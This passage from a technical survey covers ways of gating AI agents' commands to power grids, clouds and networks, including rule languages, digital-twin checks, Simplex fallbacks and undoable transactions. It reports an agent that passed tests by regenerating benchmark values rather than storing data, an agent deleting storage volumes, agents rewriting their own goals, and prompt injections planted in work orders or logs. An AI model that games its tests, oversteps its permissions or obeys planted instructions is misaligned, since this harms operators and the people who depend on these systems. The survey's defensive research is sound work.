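*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, such as a proposed action or a change in the surroundings, and a list of conditions. If all the conditions are true, the system does what the rule specifies, which may be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or send the agent back to reconsider. AgentSpec allows any command that doesn't set off a rule.

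The tests did not involve infrastructure. In a simulated household, an agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in some categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With rules it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result shows that the language can express rules against known hazards and gives much less evidence about hazards that nobody has described. Rules for self-driving software also prevented every violation in eight traffic scenarios.

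The results were less clear-cut for a coding agent that received 750 risky instructions. In two of the 25 risk categories, the agent never wrote the requested flaw. In the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs it tried to run, or 91%. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and released 58 as harmless. They were experts with time to read the code, unlike the developers in Anthropic's study, who let most dangerous commands through. The protection provided by a rule that asks the user to decide therefore depends on how well the user judges the command.

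### A short list of permitted actions

A designer can also limit which commands the agent can express. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) gives the model a structured summary of a fault in a Kubernetes cluster and accepts one of four actions in return, none of which is a deletion. The model can add one copy of a service, raise a service's processor allowance by up to a tenth of a processor, move one copy off an overloaded machine, or return a service to its previous version.

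The gate checks the action's format, its numeric caps and a list of protected targets. Just before execution, it also checks whether the cluster has spare capacity, whether moving a copy would leave too few running, whether a maintenance window is open, and how many other repairs are in progress. Under another rule, if request traces show that a service further down the chain is causing a delay, the agent may add capacity only to that service, not to the front end where users notice the problem. This rule catches wrong targets that permission and value rules would let through.

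Habibi and Leon-Garcia ran 78 recorded model outputs through the gate. The gate allowed 77 and refused one, which requested three extra copies when the cap was one. It also refused all 11 deliberately bad inputs, including a command to delete a whole section of the cluster and a request for 99 copies. The gate evidently applies its rules as written, but these results are weak evidence of safety because the bad inputs were blatant and nearly all the others were reasonable. The live experiments ran on a cluster of four machines, where a test script replaced the human approver and approved every plan that passed the checks.

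The short list did not prevent useful repairs. In ten recorded incidents where a faulty software version had slowed a service, three Claude models chose to restore the previous version every time.

### Checking what depends on a machine

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) focuses on the state of the system. In one simulated scenario on Amazon's cloud, an agent proposes to terminate a machine it believes is unused. The request is well formed, but the gate blocks it because a live map of the cloud's resources shows that running services depend on the machine. In another scenario, the gate blocks a request to shrink a cluster during peak traffic.

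When the gate approves a request, it issues credentials that work only for that action, on that resource, for a limited time. The agent in the PocketOS incident found a token with account-wide scope, which would not exist in a system that issued only these limited credentials. The gate took 11 milliseconds on average to evaluate a request. He and Yu do not report an error rate for these scenarios.

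*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a larger test of the same prototype, with 10,000 simulated requests, 2,500 of them unsafe. Written rules blocked 2,325 of the unsafe requests, or 93%. The other 175 broke no rule but rested on a false reason, such as a request to shut down a cluster because its temperature was critical when sensors showed it was normal. A second check, which compares the agent's stated reason with current telemetry, blocked all 175. The whole process added a median of 12.4 milliseconds.

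Comparing the agent's stated reason with the telemetry directly tests for one kind of hallucination, the false reading. It does not catch a bad command for which the agent gives a true reason. A perfect score is also less convincing when the same people assembled the unsafe requests and designed the gate.

### Commands that are harmless one at a time

Restarting one server is routine, but restarting forty in a minute can take a service down even if each restart passes every check. If an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds, Agent-Lock's gate therefore passes the decision to a person. It also limits how many disruptive actions an agent may take against one machine in a given period, and refuses any series of actions that would cut off the monitoring or login systems.

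Addington tested the gate on 50 synthetic security incidents, running each five times. Without the gate, a GPT-4 agent took a harmful or incorrect action in 14% of runs involving harmless anomalies. The rate was 22% for traps, which were logs with planted instructions or false evidence against internal machines. The gate cut both rates to zero but wrongly refused 6% of valid actions. The tests covered only the checks on individual plans, not the sequence rules.

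One supporting result is hard to reconcile with the rest. When Addington switched off the check on where evidence came from, eight of ten planted instructions succeeded. But a much simpler version that checked only the format of commands failed on just 18% of the traps.

Counting also doesn't predict what a sequence will lead to. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues (2025) designed *ProbGuard*, a system first called Pro2Guard, to predict this from the agent's past behaviour. In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. They record many runs and reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up. They then count how often the robot moves from one combination of facts to another to build a Markov chain, a table of probabilities in which the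 next state depends only on the present one. While the robot works, the monitor calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt when the probability of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt when it is below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
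| Warn the model when it is below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting makes the agent nearly useless. Warning the model preserves most of its work, but one outcome in seven is still unsafe, and the method relies on the model to change course, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as an untrusted proposer. The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the threshold. In driving tests, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs at 0.3, but raised them on 75% of safe runs at 0.5.

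ProbGuard built the table for each household task from 30 recorded runs, fewer than its own analysis requires for a formal guarantee. For a power network, the recordings would have to come from a simulator, since nobody would let an agent cause dozens of real overloads. A new model might also behave differently enough to make the old recordings misleading.

### Gaps in the rules

The usual objection to written rules is that the people who write them can't anticipate every situation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) concedes that if a policy leaves out a necessary condition, enforcement can't recover what the policy's author meant. He and Yu acknowledge that their hand-written policies depend on human foresight, and Addington acknowledges that a missing rule leaves a gap.

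Such gaps are easy to find in published examples. Podala Narasimha's sample policy forbids agents to delete workloads but does not mention storage volumes, which the PocketOS agent deleted. The cluster's access rights would have to stop that command. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, ran AgentSpec with three default rules that prohibit destructive file deletion, data uploads and access to system files. It studied other kinds of failure, such as an agent rewriting its own goal or doing work nobody had asked for, and an agent can do both without touching a forbidden file.

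Default denial and a short list of actions address part of this objection well. ARBITER needs no rule about storage volumes because its agent can't name a volume. But neither measure helps when the rule for a permitted action lacks a necessary condition. The rule given earlier for terminating a machine doesn't require its data to be backed up. If an idle machine holds the only copy of last year's records, the gate will approve its termination.

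Operators can also add rules as they learn. Addington recommends managing these rules like other critical procedures. Someone proposes a change after an incident, a colleague reviews it, and the team tests the new rules on recorded cases before using them. An urgent rule can go in faster, but with an expiry date and a later review. Adding rules this way makes a repeat of the same accident less likely, but only after it has happened once.

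### Turning policy documents into rules

Most organisations already have policies, but they are written in prose. Converting them by hand into rules that software can enforce is laborious, expensive and error-prone, according to earlier research that *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) reviews. Language models have made it much cheaper. In a test for *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents through the operating system, an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies in 34 minutes. Every rule compiled, two of them on the second attempt. Each rule cost $0.028, compared with the paper's estimate of about $11 for an engineer's work.

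A rule that compiles can still fail to do what was intended. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's 2024 model o1 to write AgentSpec rules, then tested them on situations the model had not seen. For the household agent, 95.56% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. In the other tests, o1's rules caught 87.26% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. A system that allows actions by default would approve every hazard the rules missed.

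Some requirements never become rules. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates for agents' tool calls, extracted candidate rules from only six of eight sections of an airline's policy and eight of twelve sections of a retailer's. On 50 airline tasks, the agent succeeded in 47.6% of attempts under ten rules compiled by a small model, and in 42.8% under sixteen hand-written rules. Because there were so few tasks, *NOMOS* does not claim that the compiled rules are better or that the two sets are equivalent. Clauses missing from both sets were not enforced or measured, so the scores don't show what enforcing them would have prevented.

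Misreadings are harder to spot than omissions. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a strict grammar so that every complete output compiles, and finds that the remaining errors are misreadings. Even a correctly read policy can lose meaning in the final step, because the enforcement software doesn't check conditions and treats duties stated with "must" as permissions. If a grid's policy states that an operator must notify the control room before opening a line, the translated rule would permit the notification but not require it. Losing conditions is especially serious for infrastructure, because every rule about the system's state is a condition.

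*Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which converts policy documents into machine-readable rules, warns that ambiguous wording produces incomplete or incorrect rules and that the model may invent plausible ones. The hallucination is then in the rule instead of the command, and it affects every later command. But a person can review a rule once, before it takes effect and without an outage in progress, instead of judging thousands of commands as they arrive. This seems a much better use of a reviewer's attention, although Anthropic's study of permission prompts doesn't show how well people review rules.

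Programs can help with the review. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a check that each written requirement has at least one rule, and an analysis that looks for contradictions, redundant rules and surprising conditions under which the policy would allow an action. A similar check in NOMOS discarded one of 15 rules from a larger model because no situation could satisfy it. The coverage check would expose the skipped sections of the airline policy, but it would miss the misread notification duty because a rule for that requirement exists. To find that error, a reviewer could send the gate a command to open a line without notice and check whether the gate blocks it.

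## The case for predicting a command's effects before releasing it

A written rule tests only the conditions its author thought of. For example, whether a power line is safe to open depends on where its electricity will flow instead, and that depends on the state of the rest of the grid at that moment. Some engineers therefore want the gate to calculate what each command would do and to release it only if the result is acceptable.

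An authorized, correctly formatted command can still do great damage. On the evening of November 4, 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a 380-kilovolt line between Conneforde and Diele. It had agreed with neighbouring operators to do this early the next morning, then moved the time forward. According to the *Interim Report* (2006) on the event, E.ON Netz told its neighbours of the change very late, and the switching went ahead without the preparation and checks it needed. UCTE (2007), the association of European grid operators, writes that the system had met its security standards until the line opened. At about 22:10, automatic protection began to disconnect other lines. The European grid split into three areas, as the regulators' group ERGEG reported, and more than 15 million households lost power. People issued this command, but an AI agent with the same permissions could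 have issued it too, and a check of only the sender and format would have let it through.

A digital twin is a computer model of the live system. The gate loads the latest readings into the twin, applies the proposed command and calculates the resulting state. It sends the command to the real equipment only if that state is within the system's limits. The language model does none of this arithmetic. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, recommend the same division of work for any number an agent reports. The language model interprets the request and picks the tools, a trusted program does the calculation, and a separate check decides whether the result can be released. When they had a language model schedule electric-car charging without an optimisation program, it left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the cars' demand unmet.

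### Three buses, worked by hand

A bus is a point on the grid where lines, generators and customers connect. In this example, a network has three buses, with a line between each pair. A generator at bus 1 supplies customers at bus 3, and bus 2 only passes power on. All three lines have the same reactance (opposition to alternating current), and each is rated to carry at most 70 megawatts (MW).

Engineers often estimate the flows with an approximation called DC power flow, which divides the difference between the voltage angles at a line's two ends by the line's reactance *x*. The angle θ is how far the voltage wave at one bus runs ahead of the wave at another.

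$$f_{13} = \frac{\theta_1 - \theta_3}{x}, \qquad f_{12} = \frac{\theta_1 - \theta_2}{x}, \qquad f_{23} = \frac{\theta_2 - \theta_3}{x}$$

No power enters or leaves the network at bus 2, so the flow from 1 to 2 equals the flow from 2 to 3. That puts θ₂ halfway between θ₁ and θ₃, so the path through bus 2 carries half as much as the direct line. The direct line therefore carries two-thirds of the load, and the path through bus 2 carries one-third.

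Suppose an agent proposes to open the direct line for maintenance. The twin deletes that line from its copy of the network, and the whole load moves to the path through bus 2.

| Load at bus 3 | Direct line before | Other path before | Other path after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | 60 MW | 30 MW | 90 MW | Refuse: 20 MW over the rating |
| 60 MW | 40 MW | 20 MW | 60 MW | Allow |

The command is the same in both rows. A rule that allows an operator to open a line only if its parallel line is in service would permit the command both times, because the other path is available. An added condition that the load must be below 70 MW would be correct for this network today, but if the line from bus 2 to bus 3 were out for repair, opening the direct line would cut off bus 3 at any load. On a real grid, each line's threshold changes with the output of the generators, the demand at every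 bus and which lines are out of service, so calculating the effect is much easier than writing down the conditions.

The intact network can carry up to 105 MW before the direct line reaches its rating. When the network carries between 70 and 105 MW, an operator would see a healthy grid with no alarms, but the command would still cause an overload.

The answer also depends on what counts as safe. Grid operators normally follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any single element. With 60 MW of load, the three-bus network meets this criterion until the direct line opens. Afterwards every flow is within its rating, but one more fault would black out bus 3, so a gate that applied N-1 would refuse the command. According to the timeline in doc.surf's *2006 european blackout*, E.ON Netz's calculations at 21:29 showed no violated limits, and its staff then assumed,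 without calculating, that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion after the switching. A twin that checked only line ratings might well have approved the switching too.

### TwinGridShield's commands and release rule

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to language-model agents. The agent has no credentials for the grid's controls. It can only submit commands with a fixed form and named fields, and the gate accepts four types of command.

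| Command | Fields | What the twin checks |
|---|---|---|
| Redispatch: change a generator's output | Generator, megawatts | Generator and branch limits |
| Open a branch (a line or transformer) | Branch | Whether the flow equations have a solution, whether any part of the grid is cut off, branch limits |
| Shed load: disconnect some demand | Bus, fraction | Limits on total and critical load disconnected |
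| No operation | None | Whether the current state is acceptable |

The gate first checks the form of the command, including whether the target exists and whether the number is in range. It then applies the command to a read-only copy of the grid's current state and solves the DC power flow. In matrix form, the equations from the three-bus example become:

$$p = A^{\mathsf{T}} B_\ell A\,\theta, \qquad f = B_\ell A\,\theta$$

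The vector *p* contains the net power entering the grid at each bus, θ contains the voltage angles, and *f* contains the branch flows. *A* shows which buses each branch connects, and *B* gives the inverse of each branch's reactance, which measures how readily the branch carries power. Since *p* is known, the program solves the left-hand equation for the angles and substitutes them into the right-hand one to get the flows.

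The predicted state *x* must lie in the safe set *S*, which means that it meets four conditions:

$$|f_k| \le F_k, \qquad P_g^{\min} \le P_g \le P_g^{\max}, \qquad L \le L^{\max}, \qquad C = 1$$

The flow on each branch *k* must not exceed its rating *F*, each generator *g* must stay between its minimum and maximum output, and the disconnected load *L* must stay within its limits. *C* equals 1 if the grid is in one piece and the equations have a solution. The release rule is then:

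$$G(x_t, a_t) = \mathbb{1}[\text{schema}(a_t)]\cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat f(x_t, a_t) \in S]$$

Here *a* is the command, the hatted *f* is the twin's prediction of the next state, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The gate releases the command only if the product is 1. In the three-bus network with 90 MW of load, the command to open the direct line would score 1 for form and 0 for effect.

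When the gate rejects a command, it sends nothing to the grid, lists the limits the command would have violated, and passes the case to a person or a separately certified controller. It also logs every decision with a digest computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry changes every later digest.

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside the safe set, on three assumptions:

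1. Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only commands that the gate has released.
3. The twin exactly predicts every quantity that the safe set refers to.

If the gate released a command, the predicted state was in the safe set. The third assumption ensures that the actual state matches the prediction, and the other two ensure that nothing can bypass the gate. This proof does not depend on the agent, so the guarantee covers commands based on hallucinated readings as well as those an attacker planted.

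An operator can make the first two assumptions true by controlling credentials carefully, which PocketOS did not do. The third is never exactly true of a physical grid, and the gate lets unsafe commands through when the twin's data are wrong. DC power flow also leaves out voltage limits, reactive power and fast dynamic effects, and TwinGridShield doesn't test the N-1 criterion.

### A thousand simulated commands

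Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with five generators and 20 branches. The system has no usable branch ratings, so Rafy set each one at 135% of the branch's normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. Each of the 1,000 trials used different loads and one proposed command. Half of the trials represented an attack in which somebody hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a tampered work order. Rafy ran the same commands through four arrangements.

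| Arrangement | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe releases across all 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 421 | 46.1% |
| Format check only | 421 | 46.1% |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 | 25.0% |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0% |

The format check stopped no unsafe commands because all of them were well formed. The text filter caught attacks with obvious wording but missed instructions that were disguised or came from a retrieved procedure. TwinGridShield blocked 461 unsafe commands and no safe ones. Of the 461, 330 would have overloaded a branch and 66 would have cut off part of the grid.

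The commands behind these figures came from a random source rather than a language model. Rafy set it to pick an unsafe action with a probability of 84% in attacked trials and 6% in the others. The 421 unsafe commands therefore reflect those settings and do not show how easily an attacker could mislead a real agent.

The zero is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same DC model, with the same loads and ratings, first labelled each command as safe or unsafe and then checked it. The gate could have disagreed with the labels only if the program had a bug. Rafy acknowledges this and treats the result as a test of whether the software implements its own rule.

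The speed is more informative. The whole check took no more than 0.44 milliseconds in 95% of cases, so there is no practical reason to skip it on a small network. A full N-1 check on a national grid would take longer, because the grid has thousands of buses and the calculation would be repeated for every element that might fail.

### Testing a whole plan on a copy of the grid

TwinGridShield checks single commands and leaves the agent to find better ones. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) also uses simulation to help the agent find a repair. It starts from a grid that already has overloaded lines, out-of-range voltages or disconnected buses. A planner agent, which is a language model, proposes a series of actions. It is instructed to try switches first, then batteries, and to cut customers' load last. An executor agent applies the plan to a sandboxed copy of the grid, and a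 validator agent recalculates the power flow to check whether the problems are gone and whether the plan has caused new ones. If the plan has not improved the grid's condition, the system restores the copy and the planner tries again. The calculation covers voltages, which TwinGridShield leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models as the planner, on networks of 14 to 69 buses with up to 29 violations at once. Four of the models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, resolved every scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite resolved 63% and GPT-4.1 nano 44%. All six had the same kind of validator, so a simulation evidently can't make up for a planner that fails to propose fixes that work. Rojas and colleagues got more modest results on cases where the loss of equipment had caused violations. Their agent fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of violations by 52.3%.

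Both sets of figures measure how well agents repair a simulated grid. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many harmful plans the validator stopped, the figure an operator would most want. Their published algorithm also returns the working copy when the attempts run out, even if violations remain. An operator who connected it to a live grid would need another check to reject such a plan.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) compares other grid assistants and finds several that validate a model's output on a digital twin or with a solver but have no step that can block the command. Unless something enforces the simulation's result, the agent can ignore it. In the paper's own control-room design, a human operator makes the final decision on any action that affects the grid.

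Judging a whole plan can allow fixes that judging one command at a time would block. Suppose two lines are overloaded and relieving both takes two switching operations. TwinGridShield would refuse the first operation because the grid would still be outside the safe set afterwards, whereas Grid-Agent could accept the pair. But real switches operate one after the other, and the grid may be in a worse state between the two operations than it was before the first. Bilal and colleagues make a similar point about communication networks, where finding a good new configuration is often easier than introducing it without temporary disruption. A gate for plans would have to check the intermediate states too, perhaps against limits that apply for only a few minutes.

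### Working out where traffic will go

Communication networks have had tools for this kind of prediction for years. Each router follows a configuration file and exchanges messages with other routers to work out where to send traffic, so a small edit on one router can redirect or stop traffic far away. Batfish, an open-source program, reads the configuration files of the whole network, including the proposed edit, and simulates how the routers would respond. It produces a table of where each router would forward traffic for each destination. A program can then check whether office A can reach server B, without sending real traffic, by following the entries from router to router until the path reaches B, stops or loops.

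In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) used Batfish to grade repairs proposed by nine language models. They generated 231 faulty networks with 20 to 754 routers and up to eight faults each. On average the faults altered 0.44% of the configuration lines, but in the worst case they changed almost half of the network's forwarding requirements. A requirement might be that a router can or cannot reach a certain address range, or that its traffic passes through a particular router such as a firewall. Each model received the network's layout, its configuration files and a list of the violated requirements, and proposed a repair without being able to test it.

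The fix score and the regression rate share a denominator:

$$\text{Fix} = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}}{N_{\text{fixed}} + N_{\text{unfixed}} + N_{\text{broken}}}, \qquad \text{Regression} = \frac{N_{\text{broken}}}{N_{\text{fixed}} + N_{\text{unfixed}} + N_{\text{broken}}}$$

*N* is a number of requirements, and broken requirements are those that held before the repair but failed after it. A repair fully succeeds only if it fixes every failed requirement without breaking any others. The table gives percentage scores for four of the stronger models.

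| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8 | 8.6 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4 | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2 | 3.5 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4 | 5.3 | 22.9 |

Even the best model left something wrong in about three out of four networks. Newer models would probably do better, but comparing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Opus should still help in choosing a model for this work. Their full success rates are almost the same, but GPT-5.2's regression rate is more than twice as high.

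A follow-up, *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), let agents run the check themselves while they worked, within a limit of 30 steps. For GPT-5 mini, access to the check cut the regression rate from 4.4% to 1.3%, but the fix score fell from 45.2% to 40.8%, apparently because the agent made more cautious edits. That drop may be avoidable. When the agent received the whole network description at the start instead of having to look up files, it scored 49.1% with the same low regression rate. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved on both measures when it could use the check.

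Some regressions remained because the check gave the agent feedback but did not block submissions. An agent could submit a configuration that had just failed, and at the step limit the system submitted the current configuration regardless. Asadli and colleagues scored the final answers with the same check that the agents could run, so requiring a pass before submission could have blocked all of these regressions. The resulting count of zero, like TwinGridShield's, would apply only to the model of the network.

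Batfish also needs a specification of what the network is supposed to do. In the benchmark, the requirements came from a correct version of each configuration, which an operator may not have during an outage. Comparing the network before and after a change helps, but some of the differences will be intended. In *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026), a project of Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, agents read the stated purpose of a change, work out which differences to expect and test for them on a digital twin. A person still approves each deployment. In trials that included past incidents at a large internet provider, the system detected every error and took six to seven minutes.

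Aether combines Batfish with traffic simulators because Batfish calculates paths and filters but not how much traffic the paths can carry. On the three-bus grid, a similar check would confirm that power can still get from bus 1 to bus 3 after the direct line opens, but would miss the 20 MW overload.

Another option is to run the routers' actual software in an emulator, which reproduces the quirks of each manufacturer's equipment but takes far more computing power. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) test agents this way on 480 tasks. They grade the network's final behavior, because a router can accept every command and still send traffic the wrong way. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) reports a much smaller emulated test, in which ChatGPT's configurations produced complete routing tables and those from Mistral's Le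 Chat left gaps.

Asking a second language model to check the change takes fewer resources, and the model can handle a vague request or a diagram that Batfish can't read. But in *Config But Verify! ReGeNet*, Zilberman, Krief and colleagues (2026) found that a checking agent improved the work of a model without built-in reasoning but did not significantly improve that of a reasoning model. They regard such a check as a complement to formal tools like Batfish.

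### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

The idea of letting an untrusted controller act only while a simpler mechanism can keep the system safe is about thirty years old. Engineers wanted to try out new controllers, and upgrade old ones, on equipment where a software error could be dangerous. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) published early work on what became the Simplex architecture in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Sha stated the principle in the title of a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", as Crenshaw (2008) recounts. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the design's three parts: a complex controller that performs well but comes with no guarantee, a simple safety controller that handles dangerous situations, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge.

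*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the Simplex architecture to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes, in which the learner drives until the instructor has to step in. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its safety controller. Engineers have also used Simplex for pacemakers and remote-controlled cars, according to *S3A* (2012). *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends it to the machine-learning components that autonomous vehicles use to perceive their surroundings.

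The monitor has to step in early enough. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test for this: predict what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the safety controller took over from then on. In the notation used for TwinGridShield, the monitor allows a command *a* in state *x* only if

$$\hat f(x, a) \in R$$

where *R* is the set of states from which the safety controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. This is a stricter condition than membership of the safe set *S*. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has not hit anything, so it is still in *S*, but no brake can save it, so it is not in *R*.

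TwinGridShield checks only the next state against *S*. That may be enough for switching operations on a grid that settles at once, but many systems respond slowly. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives the example of a data centre where moving computing work overloads a cooling circuit and slows down a whole rack. Heat builds up gradually and coolant takes time to stabilise, so temperatures just after the move could look normal. To catch the problem, the twin has to simulate far enough ahead to show whether the ordinary cooling controls can handle the heat.

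Simplex also provides a fallback when a command is refused. Sending no command works if the system is stable, but a power line that is already overloaded will keep heating up. In a power station or water plant, the existing automatic controllers could often serve as the safety controller. Finding one for a cloud service is harder because no simple program can repair every fault an agent might face.

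Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, relax this requirement by showing that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In one case study, neural networks steer groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally give unsafe commands, yet the architecture provably prevents collisions. A language-model agent could in principle work similarly, submitting a plan for returning to a safe state along with each command. The twin would test both, and the gate would refuse any command whose return plan failed.

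## The case for letting agents act when every action can be undone

If a system can always return to its earlier state, an agent may not need an accurate prediction before it acts. It can try a repair on the live system, measure whether it helped, and reverse the change if it didn't. Supporters of this approach argue that nobody can prove in advance that a plan is right, especially for a fault nobody has seen before, so agents should be free to experiment as long as their failures don't last.

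*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why tests and even formal proofs done in advance are not enough. Both compare a program with written requirements inside a model of the world, but the requirements only approximate what people want, and the model only approximates the place where the program will run. In one example, an agent asked to speed up a data store made it six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had written down the requirement that a data store must keep what its users send.

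The paper is about AI-written software, but a cluster repair plan and a digital twin have the same two weaknesses. Krentsel and colleagues still want checks before deployment, but they add a second loop in which people limit the damage from bad behaviour and use what they learn to improve the checks.

### Rewind, repair, replay

The idea is older than language models. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) developed it for the people who run large services. Research they cite attributed roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator error, and an operator facing an unfamiliar fault could hardly experiment when one wrong command might destroy users' data. Brown and Patterson wanted operators to be able to try something and take it back, as they could in a word processor, and built an e-mail server with undo to show that this could work.

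Suppose an operator installs a spam filter that throws away legitimate mail. The rewind step returns the server's storage to a snapshot from before the mistake. In the repair step, the operator corrects the filter and may change anything else. In the replay step, the server repeats the logged deliveries and user actions, so the lost mail arrives. An ordinary backup would restore the old state but lose everything that had happened since.

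Undo can't take back what people outside the server have already seen. If the repaired filter removes a message that somebody has read, the server can only leave a note explaining why it is gone. Brown and Patterson handled wrongly rejected mail better by delaying the final rejection, typically for four hours, which gave an operator time to correct the configuration and deliver the message.

### Checkpoint, execute, then commit or undo

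*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the operator's job to language models. Stratus, which the SREGym team later tested, uses four agents to repair cloud services. The detection agent detects problems and the diagnosis agent looks for the cause, but neither can change anything. The mitigation agent plans a repair and runs the commands, and the undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. An ordinary program with fixed steps controls which agent runs next.

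To tell whether a repair has failed, Stratus needs a measure of how bad things are. The severity of a state *s* is

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of violated service agreements (promises to customers about speed and availability), and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights *w* set how much each kind of problem counts. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

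Each repair is a transaction with three steps:

1. **Checkpoint.** The mitigation agent records the state of the system.
2. **Execute.** It runs its commands in order.
3. **Commit or abort.** If severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues give examples with made-up severities.

| Repair | Commands | Severity along the way | Decision | Severity afterwards |
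|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | Close it to new work, evict the old, add copies elsewhere | 12, 18, 9 | Commit | 9 |
| Upgrade a service | Stop all copies, patch, start three copies | 15, 22, 11 | Commit | 11 |
| Upgrade with a bad image | Stop all copies, patch, start three copies | 15, 24, 30 | Undo | 15 |

In the upgrade, stopping every copy of the service temporarily raises the incident's severity from 15 to 22. When the patched copies start, severity falls to 11, below where it began, so Stratus keeps the change. In the last row, the agent uses the same commands but names a faulty image, the packaged program that each copy runs. Severity climbs to 24 and then 30. Since 30 is more than 15, the undo agent restores the old version and the mitigation agent can try something else.

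A gate that judged each command separately could not distinguish the two upgrades at the first step. Podala Narasimha's sample policy, which forbids agents to scale a service to zero, would refuse both. That might do no harm here, because Kubernetes can also replace copies a few at a time, and the agent could switch to this gentler method after the refusal. But some repairs have no gentler method, and a transaction lets the agent attempt those too.

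### Why severity cannot end up higher

Chen and colleagues guarantee that, outside a running transaction, severity never exceeds *b*, its level when the incident began. They call this transactional no-regression. They assume that only one agent at a time may change the system, that undo restores the checkpoint exactly, and that a transaction contains at most *K* commands, with *K* set at 20.

The proof is by induction. Severity starts at *b*. Suppose it is at most *b* at some point between transactions. If the detection or diagnosis agent acts next, it only reads, so nothing changes. If the mitigation agent acts next and its transaction commits, the new severity is no higher than the old. If the transaction aborts, undo restores the old state exactly. In every case, severity is still at most *b*.

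As with TwinGridShield, the proof doesn't depend on how good the model is. An agent that hallucinated every diagnosis would repair nothing, but by this measure it would leave the system no worse than before.

In the proof, the limit of 20 commands mainly keeps transactions finite. Chen and colleagues chose it because success rates levelled off after about 15 steps in their tests. The limit restricts how many commands an agent can run before the comparison, but not how long they take or how high severity rises during that time.

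The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent changes it, but real incidents often get worse on their own. In SREGym's overloaded hotel service, for example, the overload causes retries, which add to the overload. Stratus could therefore reverse a good repair because severity rose anyway, or commit a useless or mildly harmful one because traffic happened to drop.

### How Stratus takes a command back

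Stratus allows only commands it can reverse. Before each change, it saves the affected object's current state on a stack. To undo a transaction, the undo agent takes entries off the top, so if the mitigation agent patched a service twice, the second patch is undone first. Kubernetes suits this method well because once the undo agent restores the old configuration record, the cluster's controllers make most of the changes needed to match it.

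Chen and colleagues designed Stratus to block some commands that cannot be undone, such as deleting a namespace (a whole section of a cluster), and to convert others into commands it can reverse. When an agent tries to delete a file, for instance, Stratus moves the file to a backup volume.

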